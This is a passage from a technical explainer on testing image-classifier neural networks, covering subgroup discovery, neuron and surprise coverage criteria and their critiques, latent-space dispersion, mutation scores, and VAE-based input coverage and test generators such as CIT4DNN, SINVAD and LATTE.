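The researchers found that held-out models repeat the pattern on the same images, but they held out no images, so their results don't show that it would appear in next year's X-rays. Testing that would require a rule for recognising images where the pattern occurs and a new labelled collection to apply it to.

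Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports a stronger claim by Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, that the model with the best average score might be the worst on 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. This goes further than the correlations support. The 6% is the PACS subset, where the rank correlation is positive, and even a strong negative correlation doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose. The abstract of the Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues paper in the conference proceedings says only that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of images.

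### Finding the weak subgroups of one network

OODSelect compares many models to find images on which their accuracy ranking reverses. A developer with a single network usually wants to know where that network fails. Finding this out requires only the network's predictions on a labelled test set.

The problem is often hidden stratification, where a class contains subgroups that the labels don't distinguish but the network handles differently, like the pneumothorax patients with and without chest drains.

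If the data record attributes such as chest drains, a program can calculate accuracy for every attribute and combination of attributes and list the lowest results. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite Slice Finder, SSD++ and DivExplorer as methods that need this kind of explicit grouping information. Searching many groups produces false alarms. The ten road-sign conditions from earlier have 1,125 pairs of levels, so a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 56 pairs even if the network were equally accurate on all of them. Developers can guard against this by searching one half of the test set and then measuring accuracy on the suspicious groups again in the other half.

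Without attributes, an algorithm has to form the groups itself. Domino, published in 2022, first turns each image into a vector zᵢ with a separate model such as CLIP. It then assumes that the images come from a mixture of groups. Each group j has a share πⱼ, a typical range of vectors, and its own probabilities for the true label yᵢ and the network's prediction ŷᵢ. Domino looks for the groups that maximise

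Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ p(zᵢ | j) p(yᵢ | j)^γ p(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

The outer sum is over images and the inner sum is over groups. With γ = 0, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone, so a group may contain both correctly and incorrectly classified images. With a very large γ, it groups them by label and prediction, so the 7s that the network classified as 1s end up in the same group whether they are faint, smudged or badly written. A value in between favours groups of images that look alike and share a type of error. Domino then picks the groups whose predictions differ most from their labels and uses the image-text model to suggest a description of each.

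In the digit reader's test set, Domino might find a few dozen crossed 7s that the network read as 4s. It would be less likely to find the ten faint-pencil digits. They would include only about one example of each digit, so they wouldn't share a label or a type of error, and CLIP's vectors might not separate faint pencil from ordinary pen. Any group Domino found would need checking on new images, because it uses the network's errors to form the groups.

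All these methods can only return groups of examples that are already in the data. If the test set has no crossed 7s, a search by attributes has no results to average for them. Domino's formula has no term for them either, so its value is the same whether the network reads every crossed 7 correctly or none. OODSelect can't find them because it chooses from images that someone has already collected and labelled. To notice that crossed 7s are missing, a tester needs an independent list of what the test set should contain.

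## Coverage measured from the network's own activations

The source code of ordinary software provides a list of every statement and branch that a test could run. If no test reaches the branch that handles leap years, a coverage tool reports the gap even if the testers never thought of leap years. Researchers have tried to get a similar list for neural networks by counting the states that the neurons can be in.

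Code coverage doesn't measure how much of a network's learned behaviour has been tested, because the code runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one image of a digit can run all of it. The learned behaviour is in the weights, and the activations, the numbers that the neurons output, vary between images. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that almost every test uses almost every neuron, so running a neuron once or a few times may not exercise all its behaviours.

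*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) also says that two assumptions behind code coverage don't hold for neural networks. The first is that inputs that run the same code either all pass or all fail, so testing one is informative about the rest. Adversarial examples break this assumption because they can be almost identical to images that the network labels correctly. The second is that more varied inputs run more of the code, but more varied images don't necessarily activate more neurons.

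### Counting neurons and ranges

DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image:

neuron coverage = |{n ∈ N : aₙ(x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the test set and aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on image x.

Two later criteria use the range of each neuron's activations on the training images, from lowₙ to highₙ. k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test set reaches:

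k-multisection coverage = (sections reached) / (k|N|).

Boundary coverage counts the regions outside the range instead. Each neuron has two, one below lowₙ and one above highₙ:

boundary coverage = (outer regions reached) / (2|N|).

Take three neurons whose activations all ran from 0 to 10 in training, and three test images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
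| Image 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, neurons 1 and 2 are covered, so neuron coverage is 2/3. With k = 5, each section is two units wide. The images reach two sections of neuron 1, two of neuron 2 and one of neuron 3, so k-multisection coverage is 5/15. Only the activation of 12 falls outside the training range, so boundary coverage is 1/6. Image 2 does not raise neuron coverage, but it raises k-multisection coverage by reaching a new section of neuron 1.

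Usman and colleagues calculated these scores for the standard test sets of several networks, including LeNet-5 on MNIST digits and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Criterion | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1% | 14.0% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 59.1% | 71.2% |
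| Boundary coverage | 0.6% | 5.6% |

Changing the threshold alone lowers ResNet20's neuron coverage from 100% to 14%. Neuron coverage also stops rising early. For LeNet-5, it reached its maximum with a tenth of the test images, and the other 9,000 did not increase it, while k-multisection coverage kept rising gradually. Usman and colleagues attribute the low boundary coverage to test images that closely resemble the training images.

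### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage, from 2019, compares each test image with the training images. Its distance-based version is the measure by which the MNIST test set filled 43% of 1,000 buckets. With h(x) for the latent vector of image x, the surprise of x is

‖h(x) − h(xₐ)‖ / ‖h(xₐ) − h(x_b)‖,

where xₐ is the nearest training image in the class that the network chose for x, and x_b is the training image nearest to xₐ in any other class. If a digit that the network calls a 7 is two units from the nearest training 7, and that 7 is eight units from the nearest training image of another digit, the surprise is 0.25. The buckets divide the range from 0 to an upper limit U, which the tester picks.

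A second version, based on likelihood, estimates how densely the training vectors of the predicted class fill the area around h(x), and treats low density as high surprise. The buckets work the same way.

### NLC and three properties of a criterion

Thresholds and buckets discard most of the detail in a neuron's activations, and neuron coverage also treats neurons as if they were independent of one another. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC) to avoid both problems. For a layer of m neurons, it averages the absolute values of all the covariances:

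NLC of a layer = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|.

The covariance of two neurons measures how much their activations vary together, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The NLC of a network is the sum of the NLC values of its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. They require three properties:

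1. Adding tests never lowers coverage. If test set X is part of test set Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
2. The order of the tests doesn't matter.
3. Coverage has a known upper bound, which can tell developers when to stop testing.

Criteria that count a fixed set of regions have all three, because a region stays reached once a test has reached it.

NLC lacks the first property. Suppose a neuron's activations on two tests are +10 and −10. Their mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score falls by more than a third, even though the new tests might be valuable boundary cases.

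Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when new tests raise it, so the final score depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, then to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and adding +5 and −5 doesn't change it.

To measure how the order of test images affects NLC, Kim and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images 20 times and calculated the score for three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the difference was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Without shuffling, the score was the same every time.

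NLC also has no upper bound, because variance has none. Yuan and colleagues had argued that network coverage isn't directly comparable to ordinary software coverage, and that developers should try to make NLC as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that this could help programs that generate tests automatically, but object that it doesn't tell developers when to stop testing. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped create a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but readers can check the critics' arithmetic for themselves.

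A coverage metric's upper bound isn't always a useful guide to when to stop testing. Boundary coverage can't exceed 100%, but the standard test sets reached less than 6%, and nobody knows how much of the rest realistic images could cover.

A further objection is that NLC loses much of the information about how neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons, written here row by row:

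Σ₁ = [4 1 0; 1 4 1; 0 1 4]

Σ₂ = [4 0 2; 0 4 0; 2 0 4]

In the first matrix, neuron 2 varies with both of the others. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 varies with neither. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both, so both have an NLC of 16/9, or about 1.78. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. But the determinant can also fall when a tester adds tests, and it is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies.

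Adding up the layers also hides information. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score reflected almost nothing of the others. They recommend reporting each layer separately, just as coverage tools for ordinary software report each file separately.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Vekariya and colleagues used a coverage-guided version on three image classifiers:

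1. Start with images that the network labels correctly.
2. Alter one, for instance by adding fog, blurring it or changing the contrast.
3. If the altered image increases coverage, put it in the queue for further changes.
4. If the network mislabels the altered image, save it as a corner case.

They ran 15,000 iterations for each network with each of three criteria, neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage. Each run produced between 12,868 and 14,476 corner cases.

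These numbers don't show that coverage helped, because altering images at random might have found as many errors. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that counted the error-revealing inputs produced by coverage-guided generators, but only eight that examined the effect of the guidance itself. In comparisons they describe, gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-guided methods. However, retraining on the inputs from one kind of method didn't fix the errors that the other found, so the two may complement each other.

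An altered image must also still match its original label. Vekariya and colleagues checked this with an automatic validator, a variational autoencoder that rejects images it can't rebuild accurately. It accepted 99.56% of the corner cases on average, but they had set it leniently, to reject only 0.01% of ordinary images, and they don't report having people check the results. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which people found that generated images often no longer matched their original labels.

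### Distance from the class centre

Vekariya and colleagues made their corner cases to evaluate a new measure, Latent Space Class Dispersion (LSCD). For each class i, they average the latent vectors of the training images to get a centre cᵢ. They then take the mean distance from this centre to the vectors of the test images that truly belong to the class, which form the set Sᵢ:

LSCDᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ ‖h(x) − cᵢ‖, summed over x in Sᵢ.

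The overall LSCD is the average over all classes. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that a test set with an LSCD close to the training set's mostly tests familiar parts of the latent space and leaves out sparse regions and the areas near decision boundaries.

They compared ordinary test sets with corner cases for MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The corner cases in the table come from fuzzing with neuron coverage.

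| | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, test set | 98.60% | 92.83% | 99.71% |
| Accuracy, corner cases | 3.93% | 9.46% | 1.61% |
| LSCD, test set | 25.27 | 6.14 | 55.71 |
| LSCD, corner cases | 57.17 | 10.73 | 186.73 |
| Surprise coverage, test set | 43% | 62% | 58% |
| Surprise coverage, corner cases | 61% | 53% | 77% |

The LSCD of the training sets was 25.10 for MNIST and 6.08 for SVHN, almost the same as for the test sets, as we would expect for data from the same source.

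The fuzzer saved only images that the network got wrong, so the low accuracy on the corner cases is not evidence for LSCD. The accuracy should have been zero, and the paper doesn't explain why it wasn't.

Their high LSCD also results partly from how they were selected. In these networks, the latent vector consists of the logits, and the largest logit determines the predicted label. A misclassified image's vector is therefore on the wrong side of a decision boundary, usually far from the centre of its true class. Surprise coverage compares an image with the class the network chose, so it doesn't have this built-in link to errors. Vekariya and colleagues consider the link a strength of LSCD because it separates correct from incorrect answers. But calculating LSCD requires the true labels, and a tester who has them can count the errors directly.

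LSCD also falls when a tester adds easy images, because it is a mean. If a class has two test images at distances of 20 and 60 from the centre, its LSCD is 40. Adding two images at a distance of 10 lowers it to 25, although the test still includes the original two. With the MNIST data, adding the 10,000 ordinary test images to the 14,129 corner cases would lower LSCD from 57 to about 44, if both sets have the same mix of digits. A tester could raise the score by deleting every image except the most distant one in each class.

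LSCD therefore lacks the first of Kim and colleagues' three properties. It also has no upper bound. Doubling every logit would double LSCD without changing any predicted label, so scores from different networks aren't comparable. Because LSCD is a mean distance, it doesn't show which regions the test reached. A thousand images clustered in one remote spot can have the same LSCD as a thousand spread in every direction around the centre.

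### Mutation score

The main evidence for LSCD is its correlation with mutation score. In mutation testing, developers put deliberate faults into a system and check whether their tests notice. Vekariya and colleagues trained 129 faulty networks, called mutants, with 15 kinds of fault, such as wrong training labels, missing training images or an unsuitable learning rate. If m is the original network and m′ a mutant, the mutation score of test set T is the share of tests on which they disagree:

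MS = |{x ∈ T : m(x) ≠ m′(x)}| / |T|.

This is expensive because every mutant needs its own training run. A measure that closely followed the mutation score without any mutants would save a lot of computing. The table gives Pearson correlations across the mutants:

| Correlation with mutation score | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Surprise coverage | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
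| Accuracy | −0.94 | −0.93 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

LSCD follows the mutation score much more closely than surprise coverage does. It is also much faster to calculate, taking under three minutes for all 129 mutants, compared with about 100 minutes for the faster implementation of surprise coverage.

But plain accuracy follows the mutation score even more closely, because on an ordinary test set a mutant's accuracy nearly determines its mutation score. Suppose the original network is right on 98.6% of the tests and a mutant is right on 60%. They must disagree on at least 38.6% of the tests, the difference between their accuracies. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 41.4%, the sum of their error rates (1.4% + 40%).

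The correlations also mostly reflect differences between networks, since each is computed across 40 to 47 mutants. They show that LSCD tends to be higher in more badly damaged networks. A developer usually has one network and wants to know which of several test sets would reveal more of its faults. To answer that question, the researchers would have to compare many test sets of the same size on the same network.

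### Whether coverage tracks errors

Early studies of coverage criteria had a related flaw. Researchers added adversarial examples to a test set and took the resulting rise in coverage as a sign that the criterion responds to errors. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the larger number of images could explain the rise. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

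They then compared test sets of equal size. For each of nine combinations of dataset and network, they made sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 images with varying shares of adversarial examples and calculated seven coverage scores for each set. k-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial examples in only one of 29 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 13. The other criteria that count neurons or their ranges also did badly. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better and had a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine combinations.

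Its success depended on the upper limit U, which testers can use to exclude irrelevant images, such as an apple in a test of traffic signs. When Chen and colleagues lowered U to exclude the most surprising tenth of the values, most of the correlations they rechecked turned negative. For one type of attack on an MNIST network, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21. They found no guidance on how to choose U for a new dataset.

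On test sets with only ordinary images, no criterion had more than a weak correlation with the share of errors. Even a criterion that responds to errors could easily show a weak correlation here, because randomly drawn sets contain similar numbers of errors. By the binomial formula, the error rate between sets of 1,000 images varies by about 0.4 percentage points for an MNIST network with 98.7% accuracy, and by about 1.5 points for an ImageNet network with 65% accuracy.

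Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used ordinary images, but counted faults instead of errors. If a network misreads 50 crossed 7s for the same reason, that is 50 errors but one fault. They grouped misclassified images that looked alike and were misclassified in a similar way, and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping for one network, they retrained it on 85% of a group. It then correctly labelled an average of 67% of the rest of that group, but only 28% of the images in other groups, so the groups seem to have partly separate causes.

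They then drew random test sets of five sizes for six combinations of dataset and network, which gave 30 settings. The table shows how often each measure had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
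| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about one positive result in 30, so the coverage criteria did little better than that.

Geometric diversity doesn't use the network under test at all. It takes a vector of features for each image from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and puts these vectors in the rows of a matrix V. The score is

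det(V Vᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. Two identical images make it zero, and very different images make it large.

The researchers had also used image features to group the errors, so a more varied test set might reach more groups automatically. To check this, they grouped all the test images, including those the network labelled correctly. Test sets that reached more of these general groups did not tend to find more faults, which counts against that explanation.

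Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when developers deliberately raise neuron coverage. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, covering eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. The images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher.

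Some of this is a side effect of the method. The attack had to fool the network and spread the activity at the same time. As the researchers gave more weight to spreading the activity, the attack's average success rate at fooling the network fell, from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the most. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. Harel-Canada and colleagues present it that way, and they don't claim that the measure is useless.

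Some evidence favours coverage. Usman and colleagues made sets of 800 MNIST images, each set covering between one and ten of the digits. The network's accuracy stayed between 95.9% and 97.5%, so it didn't reveal that some sets lacked most digits. Eleven of the 14 versions of the criteria were highest for the set with all ten digits. Labels would also have revealed the missing digits, but most coverage criteria don't need labels, so testers can use them to choose which images to label.

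The criteria were less reliable at revealing a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data. The backdoor here made the network classify any digit as a 7 if the image had a white square in the corner. When Usman and colleagues replaced up to a tenth of the test images with digits that had the square, coverage rose under only five of the 14 versions of the criteria. These were boundary coverage, a variant that counts only the upper boundary, both versions of k-multisection coverage, and a version that counts the most active neurons in each layer.

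Guo and colleagues' survey includes 19 empirical studies up to May 2025, and the results of the later ones are also mixed. In one of these, from 2024, Wang and colleagues found that surprise coverage was a better indicator of errors on ordinary images than criteria based on single neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Aghababaeyan and colleagues' results. Most of this research used image classifiers such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet, so it provides little evidence about language models.

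### Coverage, diversity and fault detection

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three properties of a test set as one: how many errors it produces, how many conditions it reaches, and how diverse its inputs are. In the digit example, a thousand faint-pencil digits would produce a thousand errors, but all from one fault and in only one of the ten writing conditions. They could still be very diverse if a thousand different people wrote them. Ten digits, one from each condition, would reach all ten but might produce only one error.

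Kim and colleagues argue that Yuan and colleagues confused these properties when they evaluated NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion must rank certain test sets in a fixed order. Adversarial examples, for instance, had to score higher than the ordinary test set because they reveal more faults. They then showed that NLC produced this order. Kim and colleagues reply that a test set of only unusual cases can reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. This objection is sound, and it also applies to studies that reject a criterion because it doesn't rise with the share of adversarial examples.

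In another part of the ranking, Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues objected because they found that such copies can produce almost the same average distribution of activations as the full CIFAR-10 test set. This objection is weaker, because a small random sample often matches the averages of a large collection without containing its rare cases. For example, 100 digits could match the average activations of the MNIST test set without including any written in faint pencil.

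They also challenged the assumption that ordinary images must rank above images with adversarial noise too weak to change the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary test set detected 44 of 101 mutants and the noisy version detected 46. This suggests that the noisy images aren't much worse at detecting mutants, though a difference of two doesn't show that they are better.

Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating coverage criteria on a series of test sets, each containing the one before. Each set then covers at least as much as the previous one, so nobody has to assume which is better. Researchers can check how much coverage rises under each criterion at each step and whether the larger sets also detect more faults. For now, the faults would mostly have to be artificial, because there is no comprehensive benchmark of real ones.

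Even a criterion that did well in such a test could miss inputs that the network fails to tell apart, like the mouse that shares a cat's latent vector. Adding the mouse to a test set that contains the cat would not change surprise coverage. Geometric diversity would probably rise, because it uses features from a network that learned to distinguish many more kinds of object.

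## Coverage measured in a learned model of the inputs

Geometric diversity did well in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' comparison, even though it doesn't use the network under test. But it gives one number for a whole test set and doesn't show which kinds of image are missing. To get a list of regions, researchers have used the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training images.

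The list of regions is the same for every classifier trained on those images. Dola and colleagues call their version of this measure Input Distribution Coverage. In one of their set-ups, the MNIST test set covers 59% of the regions, and a better or worse classifier would not change this figure.

### Counting a few factors at a time

Byun and Rayadurgam first proposed this kind of coverage, which they called manifold combination coverage. They divided the range of each latent variable into intervals and counted the combinations of intervals, one from each variable, that a test set reached. Dola and colleagues calculate that some of their own models would have about 10⁸¹ such combinations, far too many for any test set to cover.

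Software testers have long had a way around this problem. In combinatorial testing, they count only the combinations of two or three factors at a time. With k factors at p levels each, the number of combinations of t factors is

(k choose t) × pᵗ.

With the ten road-sign factors at five levels each, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 pairs of levels for each choice, which gives the 1,125 pairs. Each photograph shows 45 pairs, so at least 25 photographs are needed to show them all, and 200 would nearly always show all or almost all of them. If every level were equally likely, 200 random photographs would miss an average of 0.3 pairs.

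Pairwise coverage doesn't account for failures that occur only when three or more conditions combine. The same 200 photographs would miss about 20% of the 15,000 three-way combinations and 73% of the 131,250 four-way combinations.

### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

Photographs don't come with a list of factors, so Dola and colleagues use the VAE's latent numbers instead:

1. Remove implausible images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs discards test images that look too unlike the training data.
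2. Encode the rest. The VAE's encoder gives each image a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent number. The means serve as the image's coordinates.
3. Drop the dimensions that carry no information.
4. Cut each remaining dimension into intervals that are equally probable under a standard normal distribution. With four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. Keep the cells that are probable enough. The tester chooses a share of the distribution to cover, such as 99.99%, and ignores combinations of intervals that lie wholly outside it.
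6. Count the combinations of t intervals that the test images reach, and divide by the number possible.

The first step matters because implausible images can inflate a coverage score. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined images from three earlier test generators and judged 42% of them invalid on average. In one example, adding invalid digits to valid ones raised neuron coverage from 69% to 81%. They assessed validity with a VAE trained on the same training data, so "invalid" here means unlike those data.

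The third step relies on how a VAE learns. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and has to rebuild the image from such draws. For each latent number, the standard training objective adds a penalty of

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

An image with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.9, which is worthwhile if the dimension helps to rebuild the image. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives only noise from that dimension. Dola and colleagues drop a dimension if its average penalty is below 0.01. In one of their VAEs for CIFAR-10, 11 of the 64 latent dimensions remained.

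The fifth step uses each code's distance from the origin. In a space with many dimensions, a random code is rarely very close to the origin, because all its coordinates would have to be near zero at once. It is also rarely very far away, so most random codes lie in a shell around the origin. In five dimensions, the shell that contains 99.99% of them runs from a distance of 0.25 to 5.22.

Dola and colleagues illustrate the method with four dSprites images, one of them completely black. The detector removes the black image. The VAE has five informative dimensions, each divided into four intervals, so there are 20 intervals to reach when t = 1. The three remaining images reach 11 of them, so coverage is 55%.

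### What the percentage means

The 59% for MNIST comes from a VAE with six informative dimensions, 20 intervals per dimension and combinations of three. This gives 20 × 8,000 = 160,000 combinations. If the digits' codes followed the assumed normal distribution exactly, 10,000 random digits would miss a given combination with probability

(1 − 1/8,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 29%.

Even a perfect random sample would therefore cover only about 71%. Much of the shortfall comes from how fine the grid is, so it does not mean that 41% of the kinds of digit are missing. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals so that no test set would exceed 80%, which left room for coverage to rise in their experiments.

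The coverage percentage also depends on the VAE. The same images scored highest under the VAEs whose codes best matched a normal distribution. The score is therefore useful for comparing test sets under one VAE and one grid, but there is no natural threshold for adequate coverage.

### Does it respond to variety and to errors?

The best evidence for the method comes from dSprites, where the true factors are known. Dola and colleagues enlarged a test set either with images that had a new feature, such as a new shape size, or with about nine times as many images that had no new feature, and compared the two.

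For example, images of the two smallest sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. In 585 of 750 comparisons, images with new features raised coverage more than additional images with the original features. The exception was orientation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so some new orientations added no new pictures.

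The evidence linking coverage to errors is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey-scale pictures of clothing. But they built each series of test sets by adding images to the previous set, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall. If both rise at every step, their rank correlation is exactly 1 whatever the coverage measure, and the number of images would correlate with errors just as strongly. Comparing test sets of equal size, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, would show whether the sets with higher coverage contain more errors.

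Dola and colleagues also split the MNIST test set into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. Coverage fell from 59% on the full set to 36% and 33% on the two parts, while the mutation score stayed at 100% for one part and fell only to 93% for the other. But some of the fall in coverage comes from having fewer images. In the idealised calculation above, using a random half of the digits would lower coverage from 71% to about 46%.

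### New tests for empty cells

A VAE can also help fill the gaps it finds. A tester picks a point in an empty cell and runs the decoder to turn it into an image. In the dSprites example, two new images covered all nine missing intervals.

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test generator, CIT4DNN. It builds a list of cells that together contain every combination of t intervals, then decodes a point from each cell. The list depends on the number of dimensions and the grid but not on the images, so testers can reuse it for another dataset. Swapping its columns gives a new list with the same coverage. For MNIST, CIT4DNN covered every three-way combination in the central 99% of the latent distribution with 14,658 images, whereas random sampling needed about 100,000.

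CIT4DNN's advantage over random sampling is much larger for rare inputs. In a region just outside the central 99.99%, where about one random code in 10,000 falls, CIT4DNN covered all three-way combinations with 16,073 images in 74 seconds. Random sampling tried 1.5 billion codes in an hour and covered 88% of the combinations.

There is some evidence that these cells correspond to differences people can see. The researchers compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, which generates images by varying features that people chose, such as a digit's slant and brightness. CIT4DNN's common and rare images together covered more of a map of those features than DeepHyperion-CS's images did. CIT4DNN also took under two minutes, compared with an hour for DeepHyperion-CS.

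The researchers looked for faults by running two networks on each image and counting the disagreements. TaxiNet contains pictures of airport runways, and Udacity contains simulated views from a car. The networks for these two datasets output an angle, so they disagreed if their angles had opposite signs and differed by more than a set amount.

| Dataset | Disagreements, central 99% | Disagreements, rare region |
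|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Disagreements were more common among rare images on four of the five datasets, and nearly four times as common on MNIST. This could mean that the networks are worse at rare but legitimate digits, or that the decoder produces worse digits in rare regions. The researchers measured realism only in the central region, and they expect images too far from the center to stop resembling the training data.

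### Is the new image still valid?

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) asked people about such images. Their generator, SINVAD, searches near decision boundaries. It starts from the code of a real image and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate codes and keeps the best. The algorithm minimises a score that equals the distance from the original code if the classifier's label has changed and is infinite otherwise, so SINVAD searches for the smallest move in the latent space that changes the label.

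For each of two datasets, MNIST digits and handwritten letters, about 300 people rated how much images resembled each of two classes, such as 7 and 9. For each starting image, they saw the original, SINVAD's version and versions from two standard adversarial attacks. SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. The two ratings for SINVAD's images added up to about as much as those for real images, so its images still resembled the classes.

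Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the VAE's latent space matches human perception better than pixel space does. That seems right, but it creates a problem for testing. If people can't tell whether an image is a 7 or a 9, a network that changes its answer from 7 to 9 has not clearly made an error.

Passing an image through a VAE can also damage it. A classifier for ten classes of small ImageNet images was 67.4% accurate on the originals, 59.5% after a large, advanced VAE had encoded and rebuilt them, and 32.6% after a simple VAE had done so. Accuracy fell without any search for inputs that cause errors, so a tester who finds errors on generated images should first check how many come from the rebuilding alone.

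SINVAD can still find real problems, even if some of its images have no clear label. Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between pairs of classes, then measured how often SINVAD could move an image from one class to the other. On MNIST, with up to 10% of the labels swapped, this success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of swapped labels, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary test error. The success rate therefore gave an earlier warning of bad training data than the test error did.

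### Who supplies the label?

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues generate test images with a conditional VAE, so they don't need a starting image. The VAE's decoder takes a class label and a latent code. A tester can set the label to "stop sign" and vary the code, and the intended answer stays "stop sign".

The method picks a random code, then moves it for 20 steps, by at most 0.5 in each dimension, in directions that make the classifier do worse. On German traffic signs, the classifier mislabelled 76% of the resulting images, compared with 8% of images from random codes. For a better classifier, the figures were 44% and 2%.

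The low error rates on random codes suggest that the decoder usually draws the requested sign. The search, however, moves towards images that the classifier tends to get wrong. The first classifier's failure rate rose from 49% with a limit of 0.25 per dimension to 91% with a limit of 1. Some of this increase may come from images that no longer show the intended sign clearly, so although the intended label is a good starting point, a person still has to check the images.

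The method then clusters the failing codes to find regions of related failures. To test the method, Speth and colleagues mislabelled about a tenth of the training images, those with the brightest edges, and trained a faulty network. Its failures on one type of sign included a cluster of 385 images whose centre was 0.41 from the centre of the bright-edged images in the latent space. All the original network's clusters were more than 1.09 away. The planted fault therefore appeared as a region, which is easier to repair than a list of separate errors.

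The approach didn't work on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, because the decoder's pictures were too blurred to use.

### Moving towards another class

LATTE, a more recent generator, also starts from real images but doesn't search step by step. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the algorithm:

1. Take a starting image, the seed, and encode it.
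2. Take an image of another class, the anchor, and encode that too.
3. Move the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's.
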